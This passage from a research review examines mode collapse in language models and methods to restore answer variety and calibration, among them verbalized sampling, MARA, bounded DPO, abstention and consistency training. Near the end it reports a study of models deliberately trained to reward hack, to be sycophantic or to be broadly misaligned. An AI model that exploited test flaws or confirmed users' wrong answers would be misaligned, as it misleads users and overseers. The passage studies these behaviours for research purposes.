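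The proof shows that a reply with the right probabilities would work, but it doesn't show that a real model gives the right ones. If every stated probability is within some margin of the base model's, the result is within the same margin. The reply would also have to list every possible answer, but a prompt for five jokes produces only five.

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity of the answers' embeddings. Across poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time did.

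They also tested the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 on the poem task at each stage of its training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, the score was 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling, or 66.8% of the base model's score. Verbalized Sampling therefore recovered a little over half of the lost diversity. The score measures only how much the poems differ from one another, so a higher score doesn't mean they resemble the base model's poems.

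A test with US states came closer to the theory. The researchers asked models for every possible answer to "Name a US state", each with its probability, and averaged the stated probabilities over ten replies. They compared these averages with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web text. The KL divergence was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, so both models' averages were close to the RedPajama frequencies. RedPajama only approximates these models' training data, and how often a name appears on the web is not quite the same as how often a base model would give it as an answer.

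Verbalized Sampling requires more text, since the model writes five answers even if the user needs one, and it sometimes lowers quality. On stories, the quality score fell from 59.7 to 54.5 for GPT-4.1 and from 50.1 to 43.4 for GPT-4.1 mini, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Longer lists of answers were more varied but lower in quality.

### How much a plain list achieves

Most of these experiments did not use the third step. For the creative tasks, the researchers made six calls for five answers each and measured the variety of all 30, regardless of their stated probabilities. The fairest comparison is therefore a request for a list without probabilities.

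| Test by Zhang and colleagues | One answer per call | List | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of poems, rated by people from 1 to 4 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Variety of stories, same scale | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Variety of jokes, same scale | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Share of the known correct answers found, 40 open questions | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Share of answers that were correct, same questions | 100% | 96% | 96% |
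| KL divergence from a fair die | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |
| KL divergence from web frequencies, US states, Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.16 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

For jokes and open questions, nearly all of the gain comes from the list. The probabilities matter more for poems and stories, and most clearly for the US states, where a list of all fifty gives each state equal weight. Accuracy also fell slightly on the open questions, where about 4% of the answers in the longer lists were wrong.

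Later comparisons found less benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left Verbalized Sampling out of its main experiments because it performed about the same as or worse than a prompt to generate all answers. With up to 50 answers per question, adding probabilities to that prompt raised Llama 8B's coverage from 89% to 90% and lowered GPT-4o's from 90% to 84%.

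*Gacha Decoding* (2026) compared several methods on the open model GPT-OSS 120B, scoring each by roughly how many different answers of acceptable quality it produced. At temperature 1, asking for a list scored 7.6 on open-ended chat requests and 1.9 on creative writing, while Verbalized Sampling scored 6.1 and 4.5. The paper's own method, which takes its randomness from outside the model, scored 10.1 on chat requests and 9.4 on creative writing.

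When the same paper repeated the test with greedy decoding, Verbalized Sampling lost between 33% and 86% of its diversity, partly because many of the creative replies became nonsense. Much of its variety at temperature 1 therefore came from random differences between calls. A completely collapsed model, as in Zhang and colleagues' proof, would return the same five answers every time, and only the stated probabilities could change how often each one appears.

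### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Jang and colleagues tested the two abilities separately by comparing ten prompts. They gave GPT-4o five target distributions, such as A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and made 200 calls per target. Eight prompts asked for one draw per call, and two asked for a description of the whole distribution.

| Prompt | What it asks for | Average total variation distance |
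|---|---|---|
| Plain request | One draw | 0.52 |
| Verbatim feedback | One draw | 0.47 |
| Apologetic wording | One draw | 0.48 |
| Third-person wording | One draw | 0.50 |
| Explicit mention of the bias | One draw | 0.52 |
| Worked examples | One draw | 0.50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | One draw | 0.43 |
| A sampling algorithm to follow | One draw | 0.48 |
| List of example outcomes | Description | 0.03 |
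| Probabilities in JSON, a data format | Description | 0.03 |

The algorithm failed because it needs a random number, and the model is no better at producing one. Suppose the prompt tells the model to pick a number from 1 to 100 and answer A if the number is 70 or less. GPT-4o picks 42 in most calls, so it nearly always answers A.

The two successes are less impressive than they look, since the prompt gave the distribution and the model only had to repeat it. Opinion polls are a harder test because the model has to supply the distribution itself. On 100 survey questions, asking GPT-4o once per question for the spread of public opinion gave estimates with an average distance of 0.22 from the real results. Asking it to answer as each of 100 different people and combining the answers gave a distance of 0.46. Even on the 25 questions where its direct estimates were worst, they were more accurate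 than the combined answers, at 0.34 against 0.49.

For simulations that need a separate answer from each imagined person, Jang and colleagues vary the prompt from call to call. They pick at random among four orders of the answer options, three phrasings of the question and three positions for the description of the person, which makes 36 combinations. With the same 100 calls as before, this reduced the distance by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36.

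Prompt changes have to affect how the question reads to increase variety. Varying only spaces, punctuation and opening words added almost no entropy and did not improve accuracy on the 20 questions examined most closely. Changes that did alter how the question reads also moved the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to the gap in the real polls, so the added variety was not just noise. But the method can only redistribute probability among answers to which the model already gives some probability, and it still performed much worse than a direct description.

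### Changing the language of reasoning

In models that reason at length before answering, the reasoning is another place to intervene. In January 2026, *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* reported experiments in which such models reasoned in one language and answered in another. The researchers began the model's reasoning with a short phrase in the chosen language, then began its answer with a phrase that switched it back to English. They tested three Qwen3 models and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 15 languages.

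With 15 samples per request at temperature 0.6, Qwen3-8B averaged 4.3 distinct answers when it reasoned in English and 6.2 when it reasoned in Hebrew. Reasoning once in each of 15 languages gave 6.6. Languages whose internal representations were farther from those of English tended to produce more variety. Mixing languages at temperature 1 was about as effective as using English at temperature 2.

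Average quality, as judged by GPT-4o mini, fell by only 1.0 to 2.2 points out of 100. The drop was larger for some combinations of model and language, reaching nearly 7 points when the DeepSeek model reasoned in Hebrew. The method requires control over the beginning of the model's reasoning, which users of open models have. The paper measured variety on requests without a single right answer, so a gain there could come with more factual errors on other questions.

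### Decoding rules

Min-p is a decoding rule that discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. This allows a higher temperature with less nonsense, but it also discards the alternatives that a collapsed model has made improbable. With the fraction set to one tenth, a token is kept at temperature 2 only if its logit is within 4.6 nats of the top one. In the 70/30 test, GPT-4o's logits for A and B were 14.75 nats apart, so min-p would remove B.

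Evidence that min-p has a general advantage is also weak. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) reports a new study with human raters in which min-p was no better than ordinary or top-p sampling in quality, diversity or the balance between them. It did better at some high temperatures, but those settings gave lower quality and less diversity than other available settings. Min-p can still be combined with a different prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' poem tests on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B, Verbalized Sampling kept its advantage over direct requests and requests for lists when all three used min-p.

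### What happens to false claims

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tested factual accuracy on 300 short factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset. They collected five answers per question for each method and averaged the results over nine models.

| Method | Top or first answer right | At least one of five right |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate answers | 31.0% | 43.0% |
| Five separate answers, with written reasoning | 34.2% | 47.3% |
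| List of five | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| Verbalized Sampling, with written reasoning | 34.8% | 48.5% |

The appendix tests only accuracy, which holds up. It does not report whether false answers received lower probabilities than true ones, or whether the same false answer recurred.

With standard Verbalized Sampling, all five listed answers were wrong on 55% of the questions, and on another 12% the right answer was in the list but not at the top. On average, five separate answers from ordinary sampling included a right answer almost as often as the list did, but results differed between models. From ordinary sampling to Verbalized Sampling, the share of questions with at least one right answer rose from 26% to 38% for Claude 4 Sonnet but fell from 60% to 50% for Qwen3-235B.

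A list of false alternatives can still be useful if it shows that the model is unsure. Suppose a model always gives the same invented dissertation title. When asked for alternatives with probabilities, it might assign 40% to that title, 15% to each of two others and 30% to "none of these". The user can then tell from a single reply that the model has no firm answer. But if the software follows the third step of Verbalized Sampling and shows only one title drawn from the list, users can't see this doubt, and different users receive different false titles stated as fact. Although a random draw works well for jokes, a user asking a factual question needs to see the whole distribution.

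Making a single answer more random has the same drawback. In the earlier example with four possible titles, undoing the sharpening would help someone who compares ten samples, but someone who reads only one would get a wrong title more often.

Rewording the question can also show that a model is uncertain, if its answer changes. But in Ding's study, GPT-4.1 still made many of the same errors when different people wrote their own prompts. Jang and colleagues did not test their method on factual recall.

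### How well stated probabilities match the truth

The probabilities a model states in words can warn of errors only if they are lower when the model is wrong. The US-states test does not show this, because it compared the probabilities with how often words appear on the web. If a misconception is more common there than the truth, the probabilities from a model that reproduces web frequencies would indicate more doubt than ten identical samples do, but the misconception would still get a higher probability than the truth.

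In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) compared the probabilities that models stated for their answers with whether those answers were correct. They asked models for all plausible answers, including "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on two sets of open-ended questions, one that requires combining several facts and one that consists of medical cases.

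| Model | One answer with a confidence score | Two guesses with probabilities | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Asking for a full distribution greatly reduced overconfidence, although the small Qwen3-4B model's stated confidence was still off by 33 percentage points on average. Without the "None of the above" option, the error rose from 33 to 50 points for Qwen3-4B and from 10 to 13 points for GPT-4.1, because the models had to divide all the probability among the answers they could think of.

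The distributions helped less with separating right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.73, compared with 0.63 to 0.71 for a single confidence score. A model that lowers all its probabilities by the same amount can become better calibrated without getting better at identifying its errors, and much of the improvement in calibration seems to come from this. The AUROCs also cover all errors, and other detectors do worse on errors that appear in every sample.

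The benefit is not universal either. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B was less well calibrated with a full distribution than with a single confidence score.

Without further training, a model's single stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), an untrained baseline gave an average confidence of about 93% when right and 84% when wrong. On questions where it stated at least 70%, it was right only 24% of the time. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration even worse.

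Repeating a request doesn't show whether a model's probabilities are right. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 US airports. Each model's top choices settled quickly over repeated requests, but different models, even within one family, gave very different distributions, so they can't all be accurate for the same travellers. Changing the size of a Llama model altered the distribution more than changing the prompt did.

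A stated distribution may not describe the model's own samples either. *SelfReflect* (2025) tested whether 20 models could summarise the range of answers they would give. They did so faithfully only after being given separate samples of their own answers. That solution would fail on a collapsed question, because all the samples would contain the same falsehood. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a widely memorised misconception can be consistent across samples and confidently stated. Neither sampling nor asking for probabilities would expose such a misconception.

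For questions with several right answers, *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a prompt that asks for a separate confidence in each of the most likely answers. If the confidences had to add up to 1, four correct answers could get 25% each and look the same as four doubtful guesses.

### Five defences against confident errors

Huang and colleagues tested five defences on confident errors, again with a threshold of 95%. Llama 3 8B Instruct made 324 such errors on 4,422 factual questions. Each defence had to keep at least 97% of the correct answers, since one that rejected everything would also remove every error. None of the five asked the model for alternatives with probabilities.

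| Defence | Confident errors left | Reduction | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | – | 100% |
| Prompt to express uncertainty | 306 | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Second turn to reconsider the answer | 308 | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Vote among ten samples | 302 | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| Contrast between layers (DoLa) | 297 | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Limit on entropy | 308 | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The paper describes all five results as meeting the 97% requirement, but its figures show that the first two fall far short. The best of the three that meet it removed 27 of the 324 errors.

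The cautionary prompt made the model hedge on many questions it could answer, while most of its confident errors remained. Asking the model to reconsider had a similar problem, and left only 1.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers intact. Voting could not help when most of the ten samples repeated the same mistake.

DoLa compares the next-token predictions of the final layer with those of an earlier layer and favours tokens that gain probability between the two. It is meant to bring out facts that emerge late in the network. In Mistral-7B, however, confident false answers emerged just as late as true ones, so a late gain in probability did little to distinguish them.

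## Reducing collapse by changing the training

Developers can change the training so that the model produces a wider distribution of answers without a special prompt. Most such methods aim to preserve a variety of good answers, and researchers have mainly tested whether they do. The clearest exception is a method that limits the margin in DPO, which researchers tested by counting confident false claims.

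### Making good answers equally likely

The usual objective often has a best solution in which one answer takes nearly all the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards so that the best solution is diverse. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), modifies ordinary reinforcement learning as follows:

1. The model generates a batch of answers, and a reward model or a checking program scores them.
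2. The algorithm counts an answer as good if its reward is at least τ. A developer who knows the range of rewards can fix τ in advance, or τ can be a high percentile of the rewards in each batch.
3. Among the good answers, the algorithm picks the one that is most probable under the reference model. This answer is the anchor, *a*.
4. The algorithm gives every good answer *y* a new reward, *r*′(*y*), leaves the other rewards unchanged and continues training.

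The new reward is

*r*′(*y*) = *r*(*a*) + β ln(*p*₀(*a*) / *p*₀(*y*))

A good answer gets a larger bonus the rarer it is under the reference model. At the optimum, an answer's weight is *p*₀(*y*) exp(*r*′(*y*) / β). For a good answer, the bonus contributes a factor of *p*₀(*a*) / *p*₀(*y*), which cancels *p*₀(*y*), so all good answers have the same weight.

Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, both earn a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The common answer is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1, while the rare answer's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.22.

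| | Common answer | Rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary reward | 1 | 1 |
| Probability at the ordinary optimum | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| MARA reward | 1 | 1.22 |
| Probability at the MARA optimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a β of 0.001, a bonus of only 0.0022 has the same effect.

MARA equalises the probability of complete answers, and it counts each wording as a separate answer even when the meaning is the same. If one correct answer has ten acceptable wordings and another has only one, the first gets ten elevenths of the probability. The method also ignores differences in quality above the threshold. Because it can give a bonus only to answers that appear in a batch, it cannot bring back an answer that the model has stopped producing.

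GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on the task in which Qwen2.5-3B generates either 1 or 2. With ordinary training, all but one run had converged on a single number. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often and still used the required format.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat requests. The table shows the results on a separate set of creative prompts, with quality scored by a reward model not used in training. RLOO is the reinforcement learning algorithm they added MARA to.

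| Model | Quality | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning (embeddings) | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

GX-Chen and colleagues say that MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. The chat results support this on two of the three diversity measures. On the third, the embedding measure, MARA did no better than ordinary training and stayed below the untrained model. The number of distinct kinds of answer has a standard error of about 0.25, so the smaller of MARA's two gains could be due to chance. Ordinary training had also barely reduced that number, so there was little collapse for MARA to prevent.

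A test on a language model that designs drug molecules shows a similar limit. On one task, MARA found 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for a standard algorithm, but MARA's molecules covered fewer broad structural types (59 versus 67).

All these tests measure the variety of valid answers. None measures how often a model repeats a false claim.

### When the trainer cannot tell which answers are true

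MARA needs a reward that separates good answers from bad ones. A program can provide this when it only has to check whether the answer is 1 or 2. If a rater cannot tell true claims from false ones, both can pass the reward threshold, and MARA then makes them equally likely.

Suppose the answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 are now rival claims about a fact, and the model is well calibrated, so the first is true on 90% of such questions. A single sample is right 82% of the time, and the majority answer among many samples is right 90% of the time. If a rater finds both claims plausible, MARA moves their probabilities to 0.5 each. Single samples and majority answers are then right only half the time, because the training has removed the difference in probability that showed which claim was more likely to be true.

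The effect on the four possible dissertation titles is more mixed. As before, the original probabilities are well calibrated.

| Distribution over the four titles | One sample is right | Ten samples all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 35%, 30%, 20%, 15% | 27.5% | 0.003% |
| Sharpened with an exponent of 20 | 34.8% | 64% |
| Equal: 25% each | 25% | 0.0004% |

Giving the candidate titles equal probability would stop the model from repeating one invented title, but a single sample would be right slightly less often than under the original distribution. Equal probabilities are appropriate when all the answers are correct, but when they are competing guesses, the probability of each should match the evidence for it.

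*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related remedy. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that training aims for probabilities proportional to the rewards. The KL penalty is then needed only to keep the model near its starting point, not to prevent collapse. This remedy has the same difficulty, because if all four titles earn the same reward, the target without a penalty is again 25% each.

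### Adding entropy or favouring rare answers

Another group of methods changes how preference training treats entropy. The KL penalty is the difference between two terms:

KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀) = *H*(*p*, *p*₀) − *H*(*p*)

Here *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the trained model, and *H*(*p*, *p*₀) is the cross-entropy, which is large when the trained model favours answers that the reference model finds unlikely. The usual objective gives both terms the weight β. Soft Preference Learning, the method in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), gives entropy its own weight, written η here. The objective becomes

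average reward + η *H*(*p*) − β *H*(*p*, *p*₀)

and its optimum is

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(β/η) × exp(*r*(*y*) / η)

This is the usual optimum raised to the power β/η. If η is twice β, the power is one half, which has the same effect as applying a temperature of 2 to whole answers.

The extra weight could cancel the sharpening that typicality bias causes. If raters add a bonus of α ln *p*₀(*y*) to an answer's reward, the exponent on *p*₀ becomes (β + α) / η, which is 1 when η = β + α. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, setting η to 0.67 would return the four titles to their original probabilities, whereas MARA would make their probabilities equal.

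The drawback is that real differences in merit also count for less. If one title's reward were 1 higher than another's, training would multiply its odds over the other by only 4.4, instead of about 22,000. That would weaken the training on questions where raters do know the truth.

How much entropy to add also depends on why raters disagree. At an η of 1, the model's answers match the spread of preferences among the raters. This is desirable if the raters have different tastes, but not if some of them make mistakes. In HH-RLHF, the preference dataset used in the experiments, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time. Soft Preference Learning balanced diversity and quality best at a setting between ordinary preference training and an η of 1, but that result does not concern repeated false claims.

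*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) builds a similar control into DPO, in a method called H-DPO. In the notation above, its loss for a pair of answers is

−ln σ(η ln(*p*(*y*₊) / *p*(*y*₋)) − β ln(*p*₀(*y*₊) / *p*₀(*y*₋)))

Ordinary DPO is the case where η equals β. The paper also describes settings with η below β, which reduce entropy, so the method does not always reduce collapse. The paper reports accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, at different levels of entropy, but this test does not measure whether errors recur across samples.

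*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DivPO, a method that changes which answers form a training pair rather than the weight on entropy. It takes several answers to one prompt and trains the model to prefer a rare, high-quality answer to a common, low-quality one. In a story-writing test, a model trained this way used 35.1% more distinct words than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and its stories were of higher quality. That version judged rarity by the model's own probabilities. When another language model judged rarity, the increase was only 2%.

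This test covers variety in creative writing, and counting words is a poor way to tell whether the plots differ. On factual questions, DivPO would have the same problem as MARA, because an unusual false title would count as a rare, high-quality answer if raters could not recognise that it was false.

### Changing the data

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute much of the lost variety to narrow fine-tuning data. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models generally wrote less varied ones. They suggest that larger models fit the narrow data more closely.

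A controlled experiment supports this explanation. The researchers fine-tuned models on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 short stories and varied only how many topics or character types each set covered. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, models trained on more varied sets wrote more varied stories.

Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates the choice of what to write about from the writing itself:

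1. During pretraining, short tags in front of each passage describe its content, such as its topic, location and people. The model learns to generate both the tags and the text.
2. During supervised fine-tuning, the examples also contain tags, but errors in predicting the tags do not change the weights. The model learns how to answer without learning to prefer the narrow range of subjects in the examples.
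3. In use, the model first generates tags and then an answer that fits them. The software shows only the answer.

The researchers tested models with up to 2.5 billion parameters. In the largest, the average entropy of features such as location and genre was 8.56 for the base model, 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.30 with the new method, which therefore recovered about 85% of the lost entropy. The method hardly affected accuracy on standard tests. But it requires annotated pretraining, so a developer cannot simply apply it to a finished base model.

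Springer and colleagues tested only for variety. They recommend using tags for choices that the prompt leaves open, such as the approach to a mathematical proof, but not for the final answer. Tags containing possible answers to factual questions might preserve the base model's uncertainty, but they did not test this.

Skobelev and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on answers from the population the models were meant to imitate. This corrected the variety of survey answers. It also moved the variety of the models' programs closer to that of human programmers, whether the models had started with too little variety or too much.

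Their analysis explains why a small fine-tuning sample can leave a model's answers with too little variety. Suppose people split evenly between two survey answers. Chance differences in the fine-tuning data might lead one model to a 60–40 split and another to the reverse. These errors cancel on average, but each model's collision probability, the chance that two of its sampled answers match, is 0.52 instead of the correct 0.50. Random errors in fitting therefore tend to reduce variety, although a bias in the starting model can offset this.

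These experiments test variety but don't test whether models repeat false claims. A model can be trained to match the answers to an opinion survey because their distribution can be measured. No comparable sample shows how uncertain a model should be about the title of an obscure dissertation, and training on the real title would correct only that fact.

### A ceiling on the DPO margin

Huang and colleagues aimed directly at confident errors. In ordinary DPO, widening the margin *m* between the preferred and rejected answers always lowers the loss. Their version, Bounded Dynamic Margin DPO (BDM-DPO), stops rewarding a wider margin beyond a ceiling:

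loss = −ln σ(min(β*m*, *M*_max)), where *M*_max = *M*₀ exp(−γ*H*_ref / ln *V*)

*H*_ref is the entropy of the reference model's first token in nats, and *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Huang and colleagues set *M*₀ to 3.8 and γ to 1, so the ceiling is 3.8 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token and falls to 1.4 when it gives every token the same probability. This is meant to limit training most where the model has the least knowledge.

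The ceiling takes effect when β*m* exceeds *M*_max. The loss for that pair is then constant, so the pair no longer changes the weights. If β is 0.1 and the reference model is certain, the ceiling takes effect at a margin of 38. By then the slope of the ordinary loss has fallen to about 4% of its value at a margin of zero. The ceiling therefore matters mainly when training continues long after the model has learned to separate the two answers.

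The results on Mistral-7B, from the same factual questions as before, fit this expectation.

| Passes through the preference data | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, bounded DPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 14.7% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 1,610 | 21.3% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 35.3% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 30.7% |

The 35.3% reduction is relative to a model that ordinary DPO had made much worse. Before any DPO, the model made 1,615 confident errors, only 56 more than after eight passes with the ceiling. A developer could have avoided most of the damage by stopping ordinary DPO after one pass. The ceiling is still useful against overtraining, because it kept accuracy at 47.6% after eight passes, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 43.8%.

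Calibration still got worse with the ceiling. Between the first and tenth passes, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 28 to 36 percentage points with the ceiling and from 28 to 41 without it.

Results on other models varied. With the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, bounded DPO left 94 confident errors after two passes, compared with 132 for ordinary DPO. For Qwen3-8B, whose margins had not grown excessively under ordinary DPO, the number of confident errors was 3.4% higher with the ceiling.

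Making the ceiling depend on entropy seems to add little. In a smaller test with 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO produced 153 confident errors, a constant ceiling produced 142, and nine versions of the entropy-dependent ceiling produced between 138 and 143. The ceiling hardly changes at the entropies typical of these models. For Mistral-7B, an entropy of 0.9 nats lowers it only from 3.8 to about 3.5.

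Huang and colleagues also tested whether they could detect the remaining errors from disagreement between samples. Among confident answers, a check based on five samples had an AUROC of 0.535 before DPO, 0.508 after ordinary DPO and 0.658 after bounded DPO. This is the most direct evidence that a change in training can make repeated falsehoods easier to detect.

The improvement is hard to explain, because a ceiling can stop training from making the model more certain but should not make it less certain than it was at the start. In another table in the paper, first-token entropy falls slightly after one pass with the ceiling, from 0.907 to 0.876 nats. The paper also does not report how many false answers recurred in every sample after bounded training, so the result needs replication.

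### Training a model to admit doubt

A developer can also leave the distribution narrow and train the model to answer "I don't know" when it has not learned the fact.

One way to train a model to abstain when it is unsure is to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*c* for a wrong answer. An answer that is right with probability *p* scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining only if *p* is above *c* / (1 + *c*). This threshold is 50% when *c* is 1, as in AA-Omniscience, and 75% when *c* is 3. The best guess among the four titles is right 35% of the time, so when *c* is 1 it scores −0.30 on average, less than an abstention. Unlike most benchmarks, this scheme does not favour a model that always guesses.

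The trainer must know the true answers to the training questions, and repeated training on one question can teach the model its answer instead of when to abstain. The training therefore needs many different questions, and the model has to learn to recognize some general sign that it lacks a fact. Tan and colleagues' probes suggest that hidden states contain such signs, although the probes became less accurate on questions from a different source.

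To find what the model does not know, the trainer can compare its answers with a reliable source, which catches both errors that vary across samples and errors that repeat. Looking instead for questions on which samples disagree misses the repeated errors. The trainer would then mistake them for knowledge, and the training could make the model even more likely to state them as fact.

Huang and colleagues prompted models, without training them, to reply "I do not know" unless completely confident, then tested them on equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers. The experiments show that some models may have an ability to abstain that training could build on.

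| Model | Confident errors removed | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 7.8% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.0% | 98.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 18.3% | 92.0% |

These figures differ from the paper's summary table, which pairs the 65.2% with a reduction of only 5.6% and attributes both to Llama 3 8B. In the detailed results, Qwen3-8B lost about a third of its correct answers but three-quarters of its confident errors. Its high token probabilities had therefore hidden a usable difference between the two groups. Losing a third of the correct answers is too much for most uses, but training might improve the trade-off.

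Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% in Artificial Analysis' tests, which shows that a commercial model can abstain often. The tests don't show which part of Google's training produced this behavior.

Abstention and a wider distribution can work together. Huang and colleagues used software to withhold doubtful answers while keeping at least 97% of the correct ones. It withheld 8 more wrong answers than correct ones after ordinary DPO, and 54 more after bounded DPO.

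### Training a model to be consistent

Some researchers want models to be more consistent, which seems to conflict with restoring variety. The disagreement is partly over the word "consistency", which can mean agreement between answers to different questions or between repeated answers to the same question.

*Position*, from August 2026, argues that ordinary training judges each answer separately and so misses faults that appear only when someone compares answers. For example, a model might correct a mistaken calculation when a user presents it neutrally, but endorse it when the user claims it as their own. Or it might accept a new fact and still affirm a statement that contradicts that fact.

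The proposal adds a term to the training objective that scores related answers together. In a simple version, two answers score 0 if they are related in the right way and −1 otherwise. For example, the answers should be the same when only the user's opinion changes, and opposite when the second question asks about the reverse of a claim. The ordinary objective stays in place to rule out trivial solutions, such as giving the same reply to everything.

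A model with this kind of consistency can still vary its samples, for example by telling a different joke each time. It can also be consistently wrong, for example by always attributing an invented dissertation to the same chemist and always giving that dissertation's title when asked what the chemist wrote.

*Position* also calls for models to describe themselves, including their uncertainty, in ways that match their behaviour. That could help when a model's samples vary but it states its answer confidently. On a fully collapsed question, however, a stated confidence of 99% matches the ten identical samples even if the answer is false. To catch this error, the trainer would have to compare the stated confidence with the truth.

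*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, June 2026) tested seven methods that cover both meanings of "consistency training". Some compare several samples, answers in different formats, or a draft and its revision. Others train a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue, which is close to what *Position* proposes.

The researchers applied these methods to 108 open models that they had deliberately trained to have a fault. The effect depended on the fault:

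- Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. The two most effective methods reduced it in 80% of runs.
- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad advice. The best methods reduced it in about three-quarters of runs.
- Sycophancy, in this test, meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Every method increased it more often than it reduced it. The share of runs with a reduction ranged from 12% to 42%.

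Africa and Mani argue that pressure towards consistency tends to remove behaviour that changes easily and reinforce behaviour that is already stable. They prove a version of this for methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. These methods make a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if higher-scoring answers are less likely to have it.

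The same reasoning can be applied to false claims, which the experiments did not cover. One of the seven methods has the model generate three answers, then trains it on the one to which it gives the highest average token probability. Suppose title A has a probability of 35% and is always selected when it appears. The chance that A appears among three samples is 1 − 0.65³, or 73%. If the model learns to reproduce the selected answers exactly, A's probability rises to 73% after one round and 98% after two, without anyone checking whether A is true.

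This calculation isolates the effect of selection. In Africa and Mani's experiments, training on the model's own answers without selection explained much of the reduction in the less stable faults, while selection and revision contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

Rewarding agreement between samples carries the same risk more directly. Some reinforcement learning methods have no known answers to check against, so they reward each sample that matches the majority answer. If the model's most common answer is wrong, this training makes it even more common.

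*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) addresses a shortcut in this kind of training, in which the model learns to make its final answers agree without reasoning better. It excludes the final answer's tokens from both the reward and the KL penalty, so training acts on the reasoning before the answer. The paper proves that producing agreement by collapsing the reasoning incurs a KL penalty that grows at least in proportion to the reasoning's length. This discourages the shortcut, but training still rewards reasoning that reliably leads to a wrong majority answer.

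Training for agreement can also make agreement less useful as a check. When a model repeats a false claim in every sample, its answer to a related question may contradict the claim and expose the error. If training removes the contradiction without correcting the claim, comparing the two answers no longer reveals the error.
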